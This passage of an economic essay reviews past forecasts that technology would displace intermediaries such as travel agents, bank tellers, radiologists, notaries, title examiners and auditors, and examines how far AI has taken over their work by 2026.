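The threat to shops took much longer to arrive than Benjamin and Wigand expected. Online sales made up less than 3 per cent of American retail sales in 2005 and about 16 per cent in 2025. Retailers employed around 14 million people in 1995 and more than 15 million in 2025. Much online trade goes through new intermediaries such as Amazon. Even Dell, the standard example of a manufacturer that bypassed shops, began selling computers through Walmart in 2007.

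A less famous warning from Benjamin and Wigand was more accurate. They thought that whoever controlled the "market choice box", the device consumers would use to reach online markets, could restrict what people can buy. Regulators now make similar complaints about app stores and search engines.

### Travel agents

In 1996, the business writer Don Tapscott predicted that middlemen including travel agents and estate agents would have to find new ways to add value or disappear (recounted in Singh, *Electronic Commerce*, 2000). He was largely right about travel agents.

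American travel agencies employed 191,600 people at their peak in 1997, 125,100 in 2005 and 92,600 in 2010, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services*. In 2025 they employed 93,800, 51 per cent below the peak.

The trade press disputes the size of the decline. Travel Weekly's *How many travel agents are there?* reports a fall from 124,000 agency employees in 2000 to 64,000 in 2012, but adds that another 40,000 agents worked independently, mostly from home. Counts of employees do miss these agents, but the longer series includes many self-employed people and still fell by about half.

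The internet was only one cause of travel agents' decline. Airlines used to pay agents about 10 per cent of the fare. They began capping these commissions in 1995, before most people could book online, and by 2002 the large American airlines had stopped paying basic commissions. Many agents then had to charge travellers a fee. The attacks of September 2001 also reduced air travel, and travel agencies' output fell by 13.1 per cent that year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Still, airlines could stop paying agents because they could increasingly reach passengers online.

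Many travellers who left their agent went to online travel agencies, which are also intermediaries. Travel Market Report's *business insider report slamming agents relies on faulty numbers* cites a McKinsey estimate that online travel agencies' revenue had grown from $14 billion to $150 billion since 2001. Online agencies need fewer workers for the same sales, partly because they have no local offices.

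The decline also stopped. Travel agencies have employed roughly 90,000 to 110,000 people since 2009, except during a slump in the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* reports 61,500 people working as travel agents in 2025 and projects almost no change by 2035, although it notes that AI tools may limit demand. People still want advice on unusual destinations and help when a trip goes wrong.

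Software took over many of travel agents' tasks, and fewer people had jobs as agents. These are two of the four senses of replacement. The other two don't apply, because the law had never required anyone to use a travel agent, and liability for a cancelled flight mostly stayed with the airline.

### Stockbrokers and floor traders

In the early 1990s, people usually bought shares by phoning a broker, who could charge more than $100 for a trade. By 1998 the brokerage Charles Schwab charged $29.95 for an online trade, and in October 2019 it and its main rivals cut the price of an ordinary share trade to zero. *Impacts of the Internet on Financial Services*, an early paper on online finance, had predicted an opportunity for individuals "who do not wish to pay brokerage fees".

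Brokers remained after the fees disappeared. The number of registered representatives, people licensed to sell securities in the United States, peaked at 643,322 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *Registered reps, firms in brokerage industry decline* (2018). FINRA (2026), which oversees American brokers, reports that after several years of decline the number rose to 639,723 in 2025, less than 1 per cent below the peak.

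The work of securities sales agents has changed. Because people can make simple share purchases online, firms look for sales staff with specialised knowledge, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Securities, Commodities, and Financial Services Sales Agents*. Investors still need a brokerage firm because the public cannot trade directly on a stock exchange. Brokerage firms now earn their money in less visible ways, such as interest on customers' cash.

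Some of the risk has moved to the customers whom intermediaries used to protect. This is a version of the fourth sense of replacement, in which someone else bears the liability. A broker who recommends a share must have good reason to think it suits the client, and a client who gets bad advice can claim compensation. An investor who picks the same share in an app usually has no such claim.

Floor traders are a much clearer case of displacement. They used to match orders by shouting and using hand signals. CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, when only about 1 per cent of its futures trading still took place in them. Electronic trading had taken over the whole task, and the exchange could decide on its own to close the pits.

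### Bank tellers

The usual account of bank tellers, which people often cite as proof that machines do not destroy jobs, ends too early. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970, and many people expected tellers to disappear. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch had about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The number of urban tellers therefore fell by only about 7 per cent (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93).

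Then banks began closing branches. The United States had about 600,000 tellers in the late 2000s. By 2016 it had 502,700, according to CareerPlanner's *Tellers*, which reproduces an official forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts the number at 339,200 in 2025 and projects a further 13 per cent fall by 2035. It cites online banking as a main reason, along with video kiosks that let one teller serve several branches.

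The forecast about bank tellers looked wrong in 2007 but mostly right by 2025, more because of the phone than the cash machine. There is no useful price series because banks rarely charge customers to see a teller. When First Chicago introduced a $3 fee for some customers in 1995, it was mocked nationwide.

As with travel agents, software took over tasks from bank tellers, and teller employment fell. The bank is liable for its app's mistakes, as it was for a teller's.

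### Estate agents

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents* counts 532,200 American estate agents in 2024, about 20 per cent more than in 2016. They had seemed at least as vulnerable as travel agents. States license them, but owners may sell their homes without one, and buyers have been able to browse listings online since the 1990s.

The typical commission on a house sale, shared between the seller's and buyer's agents, was about 6 per cent of the price in the early 1990s and still more than 5 per cent in the mid-2020s. House prices rose much faster than inflation over that period, so the fee on a typical home rose in real terms.

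Singh gave one explanation as early as 2000. Besides finding a house, an estate agent negotiates the price and coordinates the inspector, escrow agent and lender. Having one person do all this saves effort, especially for people who buy a house only a few times in their lives.

Agents probably also benefited because sellers customarily offered the buyer's agent a commission, and an owner who offered nothing risked fewer viewings. A legal settlement removed these offers from the agents' listing databases in August 2024, but commissions barely changed in the following year.

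In 2018 the listings company Zillow went further and began buying houses itself, at prices set with the help of an algorithm. It gave up in November 2021 after paying too much, and wrote down the value of its houses by about $300 million in a single quarter. Software has taken over much of the search for a house, but it has not replaced the agent's whole role in any of the four senses.

### How accurate were the official job forecasts?

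Tapscott gave no numbers, so his forecast is hard to assess. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year forecasts that anyone can check later. Skift's *Every Cliche Travel Agents Wish Would Be True About Their Profession* (2013) quotes one for travel agents alongside the bureau's actual figures, and Travel Market Report's *Travel Agents* quotes a later forecast. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents* gives the bureau's forecast for estate agents.

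| Occupation | Forecast | Starting number | Latest comparable number | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Little change through 2016 | 111,000 (2007) | 73,000 (2012) | −34% |
| Travel agents | −12%, 2014–24 | 74,100 | 61,500 (2025) | −17% |
| Bank tellers | −8%, 2016–26 | 502,700 | 339,200 (2025) | −33% |
| Estate agents | +6%, 2016–26 | 444,100 | 532,200 (2024) | +20% |

All four forecasts underestimated the change, although the last three got its direction right. Recessions and the pandemic account for some of the error, and the bureau's methods have changed, so the percentages should be read with some caution. The bureau can also overestimate change. Veteran Job Center quotes a forecast that the number of travel agents would fall by 26 per cent from 2019 to 2029. Travel agency employment had fallen 12 per cent by 2025, and the bureau now expects the number of agents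 to stay flat.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Unlike these roles, radiology depends on a professional's signature in the way an audit or a notarial deed does. Radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans, sign reports that other doctors rely on, and can be sued for missing a tumour.

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and those ten years have now passed.

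AI now does a good deal of radiologists' work. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Some also draft a preliminary interpretation. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology.

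Demand for radiologists has still risen by 26 per cent since the forecast, and nearly all of them use AI daily, according to Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners, so this figure is better evidence of growth in scanning than of who reads the results.

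The articles by Dans and Jones are opinion pieces, not workforce surveys, but such high pay would be surprising if demand had collapsed. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), also an opinion piece, reports that Hinton has admitted the forecast was wrong.

Radiology could have kept growing even if the law had let software sign reports. Ageing populations need more scans, and radiologists also perform procedures and discuss difficult cases with other doctors. For most of the decade, the typical AI tool looked for only one or a few conditions, so someone still had to check the rest of the image.

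In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them or signing off on the result. Its developer accepted liability for the diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. The test is narrow, and many of the patients would otherwise not have seen an eye specialist in time, so it has added more screening than it has replaced.

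The forecast could also have done harm. A medical graduate who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have passed up a job that was well paid and hard to fill by the time training ended, around 2022.

### Ten per cent of world GDP on blockchains

A well-known blockchain forecast comes from a survey of about 800 technology executives and experts, published by the World Economic Forum in September 2015. Respondents estimated when various "tipping points" would occur, including "10% of global gross domestic product (GDP) stored on blockchain technology". Some 58 per cent expected this by 2025, and the average expected date was 2027.

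These details were lost as the forecast spread. In a Swedish law thesis, *Smarta kontrakt vid kommersiella fastighetstransaktioner*, Brandt (2022) states that the World Economic Forum predicted in 2018 that the 10 per cent would be reached by 2025. Brandt presents the view of a narrow majority in a survey as the organisation's own unqualified prediction, and dates that prediction three years too late.

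The wording is odd, because GDP measures what the world produces in a year, which cannot be stored. The forecast probably referred to the value of blockchain assets relative to world GDP, since the survey report put the total value of bitcoin at 0.025 per cent of world GDP. On a generous version of that measure, which counts all cryptocurrencies, the total was about $3 trillion at the end of 2025, or 2.6 per cent of a world GDP of roughly $117 trillion. The forecast for 2025 was therefore about four times too high.

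Even the 2.6 per cent figure makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. Most of it is the market value of coins such as bitcoin, but the forecast is usually cited as a sign that ordinary assets would move to blockchains. Digital tokens for conventional assets such as bonds and loans, excluding stablecoins, were worth tens of billions of dollars, less than 0.05 per cent of world GDP.

In the same survey, three quarters of the respondents expected AI to perform 30 per cent of corporate audits by 2025. This forecast may well have come true if it meant that AI would help with some of the tasks, but it failed if it meant that AI would take over the whole audit, since EU law, for example, still requires an approved human to sign. The respondents may not all have meant the same thing.

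### Do low barriers predict displacement?

The table rates each case on the four barriers to replacement. A low legal barrier means the law does not reserve the task for a licensed person or firm, or lets customers do without one.

| Case and date of forecast | Legal | Liability | Disputes | Coordination | Outcome | Sense of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and wholesalers (1995) | Low | Low | Low | Low | 16% of US retail sales online in 2025, more retail jobs | Some tasks |
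| Travel agents (1996) | Low | Low | Low | Low | 51% fewer agency jobs, 1997–2025 | Tasks, fewer people |
| Floor traders (no dated forecast) | Low | Low | Low | High | Most CME futures pits closed in 2015 | Tasks, fewer people |
| Bank tellers (2016) | Low | Low | Low | Low | 33% fewer jobs, 2016–25 | Tasks, fewer people |
| Estate agents (1996) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | 20% more jobs, 2016–24 | Some tasks |
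| Stockbrokers (about 2001) | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Free online trades, similar numbers of brokers | Tasks, some risk moved to customers |
| Radiologists (2016) | High | High | Medium | Low | Higher demand and pay | Some tasks |
| Land registries and notaries (from 2015) | High | High | High | High | None of twelve early blockchain projects replaced one | None |
| 10% of GDP on blockchains (2015) | Varies | Varies | High | High | At most 2.6% at the end of 2025 | Not a role |

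If displacement means losing at least a quarter of the jobs, then travel agents, floor traders and tellers were displaced. All three had low legal barriers, and none of the three roles with high legal barriers lost that large a share. This fits the idea that displacement requires a low legal barrier. A low barrier is not sufficient, though, because shops and estate agents also had low barriers and were not displaced.

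The pattern is also statistically weak. If the legal barrier made no difference and the three displacements fell at random among the eight roles, all three would still land among the five with low legal barriers 18 per cent of the time. If the table had been scored in 2007, before the number of tellers fell, it would have had at most two displacements, and the probability of the same pattern arising by chance would have been 36 per cent.

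Growth in demand explains some of the awkward cases better than the barriers do. If software lets each worker handle 50 per cent more customers, employment falls by a third when demand is unchanged, but stays the same when demand also grows by 50 per cent. The number of bank tellers rose while banks were adding branches and fell after they began closing them. Hospitals ordered more scans. Travel grew too, but many passengers booked their own flights, so travel agents gained little from the growth.

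Floor traders are an awkward case for a different reason, because replacing them required a lot of coordination. Traders had to move from the pits to the electronic market together, or those who moved would have had nobody to trade with. But exchanges controlled both markets and could close the pits, much as Australian governments could refuse paper property transfers.

Hindsight biases the ratings. Estate agents are rated "medium" for coordination because sellers needed the goodwill of buyers' agents. If the internet had wiped out estate agents, their rating might well have been "low", on the grounds that any owner can put photographs online. In a fairer test, the rater wouldn't know the outcomes, but that is nearly impossible for jobs this familiar.

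The cases are mostly American. In most of them, software took over routine tasks while people kept the ones that needed judgment. AI can also take on some of the judgment, so it may displace more than the earlier software did.

The choice of cases probably biases the record in the same direction. Hinton's forecast is famous because it failed, while hardly anyone remembers who correctly predicted the end of the trading pits. A list of well-known forecasts will contain too many failed ones, and a forecaster who relies on it will be too confident that the next intermediary will survive.

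## What work has AI taken over from these intermediaries so far?

As of late 2026, AI does much of the routine reading, drafting and comparing in title companies and large audit firms, and software handles part of the identity check for many notaries. A person or a licensed company is still responsible for the result. The effects on jobs, fees and errors are harder to establish, because most of the figures come from companies that sell AI tools or want credit for using them.

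### Title and escrow companies

Before an American title insurer covers a house, an examiner reads a bundle of recorded deeds, mortgages and court judgments, called a search package. They then write a commitment, which sets out what the insurer will cover and which old debts someone must pay off first. Qualia (2025), which sells software to title and escrow companies, describes an AI agent that reads the package and drafts the commitment. Other tools copy names and prices from the purchase contract into the title or escrow company's files, compare figures before closing and draft replies to routine messages.

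Qualia surveyed 631 people in the industry and found that nearly 90 per cent used at least one AI tool, and a third used one every day. This measure is loose because it includes chatbots and predictive text. The title insurer First American cites a much lower figure, 41 per cent, for real estate professionals in general in *AI has entered the title industry. Here’s what’s changed* (2026).

One Qualia customer, AEGIS Land Title Group in the Seattle area, reports that each examiner now completes 20 commitments a day instead of 10. AEGIS's president said only that staff can do 20 if they can just drag a search package into the system. Qualia published the figure to advertise its product, and nobody independent seems to have checked it.

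Even if examiners really did work twice as fast, the price of title insurance would hardly change. If an examiner costs $400 a day (an invented figure), going from 10 commitments a day to 20 cuts the cost of examining each one from $40 to $20. That saving is 1.5 per cent of the $1,367 that the average title policy brought in last year. In Texas and Florida the state also sets the premium, so buyers would see none of the saving until the regulator lowered the rate.

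The housing market makes it hard to see any effect of AI on jobs. Title insurers collected 15 per cent more in premiums in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as mortgage rates briefly fell below 6 per cent, according to *Title insurers see 15% premium boost in Q1* (Finkelstein, 2026). If AI makes examiners faster, a company could dismiss some of them in a slump or avoid hiring more in a boom. AEGIS's president said he valued this flexibility. Job loss ranked last among six worries about AI in Qualia's survey, though it worried respondents more than in 2023.

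There is no useful error rate for AI title examination. Title insurers' claims are low, but they can arrive years after a sale, and the industry's totals do not separate out the files that AI examined.

According to First American, complex title problems, underwriting and legal interpretation are still work for experienced professionals, but it was writing for title agents, whom it has reason to reassure. Doma's instant approvals went further by letting software decide whether to insure low-risk refinancing, though a licensed insurer still backed each policy.

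### Notaries

A German notary's office can use AI before the appointment, for example to draft the contract, summarise the land register or find contradictory clauses. Notaries must keep client information confidential, so they cannot simply paste it into a public chatbot. There are no good public figures on how many offices use such tools or how much time the tools save.

The couple buying the house would notice little difference if a program drafted the deed. The notary must still conduct the appointment and sign the deed, and the law ties the fee to the price of the house, so the couple would pay the same even if the program cut drafting time from four hours to four minutes.

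Parts of Germany have too few notaries. In September 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the rule that required lawyer-notaries to give up the notary office at 70, because too few younger lawyers were applying in many districts. The shortage is unrelated to AI, but it gives offices a reason to automate their paperwork without dismissing anyone.

In the United States, software has taken over more of the notary's central task of establishing who is signing. In a remote notarization, the signer often has two minutes to answer at least four out of five questions about personal records correctly. Software also checks the identity document's security features and compares its printed details with the barcode. Some platforms match the document's photograph with a live picture of the signer's face. The notary sees the results and can refuse to go ahead.

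Each check has a weakness. A thief who has bought stolen personal data may know the signer's old addresses better than the signer does. Software that examines only a picture of a driving licence can miss a good forgery. The German video procedure for founding companies is stricter because it reads the photograph from the identity document's chip. The issuing authority digitally signed the chip's data, so a forger cannot simply swap the picture. The notary then compares the photograph with the face on the screen.

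American notaries charge little for each signature. California, for example, caps the fee at $15, so a program that did the whole job for free would save a house buyer very little. Neither country seems to publish how many impostors get past notaries, with or without software, so it is unclear whether the new identity checks have reduced mistakes.

### AI in audits

EY is one of the four largest accounting firms, known as the Big Four, along with Deloitte, KPMG and PwC. In April, EY (2026) announced that it was building AI agents into the software that 130,000 of its staff use for 160,000 audits. It expects the technology to support all audit activities by 2028. "Support" could mean anything from suggesting questions to carrying out a whole test, and the announcement gives no figures for hours saved, jobs or errors.

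Auditors used simpler forms of AI before this. Machine learning can search all of a company's transactions, instead of a sample, for unusual ones, according to the *Thematic Review* (2025) by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. When the regulator gathered its evidence in 2024, firms were using generative AI mainly for chatbots and other office help.

By March 2026 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), was issuing guidance on AI tools that summarise board minutes or review contracts to test whether a company has recorded its revenue correctly. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator and states that the human auditor is accountable whatever tools the firm uses.

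The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) explains how an audit can go wrong even when the software works well. In one example, an auditor asks an AI tool to compare a company's internal controls with a list of criteria, one control at a time, and then give an overall rating. Each comparison may be right, but the overall rating may be too high because nobody asked the tool to look for a weakness that several controls share. In another example, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts.

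Reading more documents also does not help if they are false. Wirecard's auditor relied for years on a trustee's documents about money supposedly held in Asian bank accounts. An AI tool could have read those documents in seconds and found them consistent with the company's books, but someone had to ask the banks directly to find out whether the money was there.

### Graduate jobs

Junior auditors have traditionally done much of the routine checking, so graduate hiring is a good place to look for an effect on jobs. In September 2025 PwC planned to cut 200 entry-level jobs in Britain, and Mousicos (2025), in *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*, linked the decision to AI. A year later the firm had hired about 1,300 young people, roughly as many as the year before, according to Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*. If the 2025 cut went ahead in full, the intake fell by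 about 13 per cent and then stayed flat.

PwC's British chief executive, Marco Amitrano, blames the economy and rejects the idea that AI will reduce the number of young people the firm hires. Amitrano's American counterpart has said that PwC is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Both executives have an interest in how the firm looks to applicants and clients, and their figures mix auditors with consultants and tax advisers.

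In *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*, Ward-Brennan (2026) mentions reports that graduate intakes have fallen at all four firms because of both AI and the weak economy. The weak economy also makes trained staff slower to leave for other jobs, so firms need fewer recruits even if AI saves no work. AI has probably reduced junior hiring somewhat, but nobody has separated its effect from the other causes.

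All four firms have rebuilt or are rebuilding their graduate training, because AI now handles many of the tasks graduates used to learn on. The FRC guidance mentions the risk that human expertise will erode over time, but sets it aside to focus on the quality of individual audits. The risk matters because the partners who must answer for AI's work in 2040 are among today's trainees.

### Who gets the savings?

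The clearest case of a client obtaining a lower audit fee because of AI is that of KPMG International, which coordinates the national KPMG firms. It told its auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor. The fee fell 14 per cent, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026).

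KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well, so AI may account for only part of the cut. Few other clients know as much as KPMG about what an audit costs to produce, and most have not received a similar reduction. The same article cites a survey published in November 2025 that found average audit fees had risen in all but one of the European countries it covered.

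Audit fees could have risen even if AI saved the firms money, because salaries also rose and the firms spent heavily on the software. KPMG told the newspaper that developing and running AI systems can add to costs. If AI has made audits cheaper to produce, the firms have so far kept most of the savings.

Some firms also see AI as a way to sell more. In November 2026 the FRC warned audit firms not to exaggerate what their AI can do in order to sell extra services to the companies they audit (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*). An auditor hoping to sell a client more services has a reason to avoid upsetting that client.

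### Are audits getting better?

The best public measure of audit quality comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator. It inspects some of each large firm's audits every year and reports how often the auditors gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts in those cases were not necessarily wrong.

The Big Four's results improved sharply in 2025:

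| Firm | Deficient audits, 2024 inspections | Deficient audits, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| EY | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 16% | 9% |
| Deloitte | 14% | 5% |
| Big Four combined | 20% | 8% |

The 2024 figures for individual firms come from Jenkins (2026), *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?*, and the 2025 figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. For Deloitte in 2025, Jenkins gives 9 per cent and Thomson Reuters gives 5 per cent. The lower figure is more likely, because the regulator inspects a similar number of audits at each firm and only 5 per cent produces the combined rate of 8 per cent.

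Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that EY attributed its inspection result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including more use of AI. Under the same programme, EY also dropped unnecessary audit steps, paid for training and raised pay, any of which could have helped. Jenkins notes that the inspections came too early to cover the generative and agentic tools EY introduced in 2026. The inspections are therefore at most evidence about older kinds of AI.

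CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the results may instead have improved because the regulator became more lenient. Since 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent, but would have been 14 to 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued. The article puts the odds that chance alone produced the drop at one in 14,000.

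The reports also came out in August instead of March, and their dates were spread over nine weeks, which could mean some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings. According to the article, this is speculation about a confidential process.

The drop is very unlikely to be luck, at odds of one in 14,000, but it could reflect better audits, softer inspections or a change in which audits the regulator picked, since it chooses most of them for their risk. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025. Comparing them with the Big Four does not settle the cause, because the Big Four have both more money for AI, which could improve their audits, and more influence in Washington, which could soften their inspections. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports that the regulator saw improvement across a broad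 range of firms, but this is the regulator's own assessment.

The firms may not know how much AI has helped. The FRC review covered the British arms of the Big Four and two other firms, and found that in 2024 none formally measured how its automated tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used a tool, so that they could pay for the right number of licences. The firms said they wanted to do better. An independent test would give teams with and without AI the same set of accounts, with known errors planted in them.

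### AI and property fraud

AI may also create work for trust intermediaries by making impersonation easier. In a typical seller impersonation, a criminal picks a vacant plot with no mortgage, because there is no occupant or lender to notice, then offers it at a low price under the owner's name and insists on signing remotely. A survey for ALTA, the title insurers' association, found that 28 per cent of title companies had encountered at least one such attempt in 2023, and 19 per cent in April 2024 alone. These figures include failed attempts, and ALTA's members sell protection against this fraud.

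Generative AI can write a convincing e-mail in the owner's name, produce an image of a driving licence or put another face on a video call. In 2024 a title agent in Florida became suspicious of the supposed owner of a vacant lot and asked for a video call. The woman on the screen did not respond to questions, and her face turned out to be a missing person's. The sale fell through. Earlier that year, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of real people.

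These cases show that criminals use the technology, but not how often. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, especially forged identity documents, but it did not say how many. It can also be hard to tell how a forger made a document. In 2024 a website called OnlyFake claimed to use neural networks to produce pictures of identity documents for $15 each. Journalists used one of the pictures to pass an identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange, but the claim about neural networks came from the seller.

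Figures for property fraud do not show an obvious surge. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses from real estate fraud of $397 million in 2022, $145 million in 2023 and $174 million in 2024. Losses were highest in 2022, although ChatGPT was released only near the end of that year. The category also includes rental and timeshare scams, and many victims never complain, so seller impersonation could have risen even though the total fell. Losses from fraud in which criminals use hacked or imitated business e-mails to divert payments were much larger, at $2.8 billion in 2024, but that category covers all kinds of businesses. Neither total shows how many of the criminals used AI. Detected fraud against the land register in England and Wales was also rare in 2024–25.

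Fear of fraud is already increasing demand for checks. Fraud and data security were the top two AI-related concerns in Qualia's survey, and Sweden added identity requirements to its land registration rules this year. But the extra work may not go to the existing intermediaries. A company that reads passport chips could get much of it, and the Arup case suggests that a notary who only watches a video may add less protection than before.

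### Has AI replaced an intermediary in law?

No clear case is known of an AI system becoming a notary, escrow agent or statutory auditor in its own right, or of an AI developer taking over such a professional's liability to the public. The evidence is strongest for audits in Britain, where the regulator has explicitly ruled this out. A small exemption or local experiment elsewhere could have gone unnoticed. In related roles, a human arbitrator still issues the awards that the American Arbitration Association's AI system drafts, and named solicitors are accountable for the work of Garfield.Law.

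Two schemes have shifted liability when a largely automated check is done, but neither has shifted it to the software's supplier. Since 2021, the land registry for England and Wales has offered lawyers and conveyancers a "safe harbour" if they check a client's identity in a prescribed way. Software reads the chip in the client's passport and matches the photograph with the client's live face. If the client still turns out to be an impostor, the state bears the loss, and the registry will not try to recover it from the lawyer or conveyancer as it otherwise might.

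The other scheme is a pilot in American title insurance, which the US government announced in March 2024. Fannie Mae, a government-controlled company that buys mortgages from banks, would stop requiring a lender's title policy for some low-risk refinancing. A records search would first have to give enough confidence that the house carried no earlier debts. The White House expected homeowners to save $750 on average. This comes close to removing an intermediary, because the loan can go ahead without a title insurer's guarantee. But Fannie Mae bears the loss if the search misses an old mortgage.

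## How should replacement by AI be forecast?

By late 2026, AI had taken over much of these intermediaries' work, but the intermediaries still held the licences and bore the losses. The blockchain land projects suggest that this arrangement could last a long time, but they are a useful guide only if AI resembles blockchains in the ways that affected those projects' outcomes.

### Is AI another blockchain?

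Blockchains offered better record-keeping, often to registries that already kept good records. AI does the checking and drafting, which cost far more than storing records. In American title insurance, for example, cheaper searches could save more than a safer archive would.

A firm can also adopt AI on its own, whereas a shared ledger is of little use until most parties to a sale have joined. AI improves quickly, so a tool that misreads a mortgage release this year may read it correctly next year. Hashes already worked perfectly in 2016, so better ones could not have helped a land registry.

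The analogy is stronger for what happens after the checking. Even if an AI system examined German house sales more reliably than any notary, a contract made without a notary would still be void. Somebody would also need enough money to pay for the system's mistakes, even if it made only one in 100,000 sales.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how companies use AI services, similarly argues that one organisation may own the model that does a task while another has the evidence and review procedures needed to defend the result. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) suggests that AI agents might negotiate publishing and music licences cheaply, but that creators could still want a publisher or record label to bear the risk of poor sales. Doma fits this pattern, since its algorithm approved policies but a licensed insurer had to pay the claims.

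The failed blockchain land projects are therefore weak evidence about whether AI will do an intermediary's work or reduce the number of jobs, but better evidence about whether the law will stop requiring the intermediary or someone else will take over its liability.

### The argument for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. Narayanan also co-wrote the Bitcoin textbook with the car example.

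"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use the products, and use then spreads through society. The last stage can require new laws and ways of organising work, so a sudden advance in methods does little to shorten it. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories.

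Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, they examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a more complex tool for detecting sepsis, which missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs during testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A title-search tool could fail in the same way if it were trained on notes that examiners add to a file after finding a problem.

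They also warn against predicting a profession's future from AI's exam results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models recall well, and is a poor test of the rest of a lawyer's work.

According to the essay, when a person must approve every AI decision, thorough review uses up much of the saving from AI, so the reviewer either starts approving without looking or loses business to a less careful rival. German law protects notaries from such rivals, but it cannot easily stop notaries from reading out AI drafts they have barely checked.

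Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, applied these ideas to American lawyers and found three bottlenecks:

- Rules against practising law without a licence discourage new services. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits over these rules since at least 2011.
- Opposing sides can use cheaper work to produce more of it. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016.
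- Judges and clients still need time to understand what they decide or sign.

The second bottleneck seems less important for notaries and escrow agents, because they serve both sides of a transaction. But they must guard against forgers, who also have AI, so some of the gain from easier checks may go into catching forgeries that AI has made easier to produce.

### A reply from the AI Futures Project

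The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then advance very rapidly. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the group replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, although the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cited one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Many of these people had not waited for their institutions' approval.

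Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such figures mix serious uses with mundane ones, such as transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that many limits on AI lie outside the software, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

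AI has advanced considerably since then. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote of growing evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. This undermines forecasts that assumed agents would get stuck, but not the argument about external limits.

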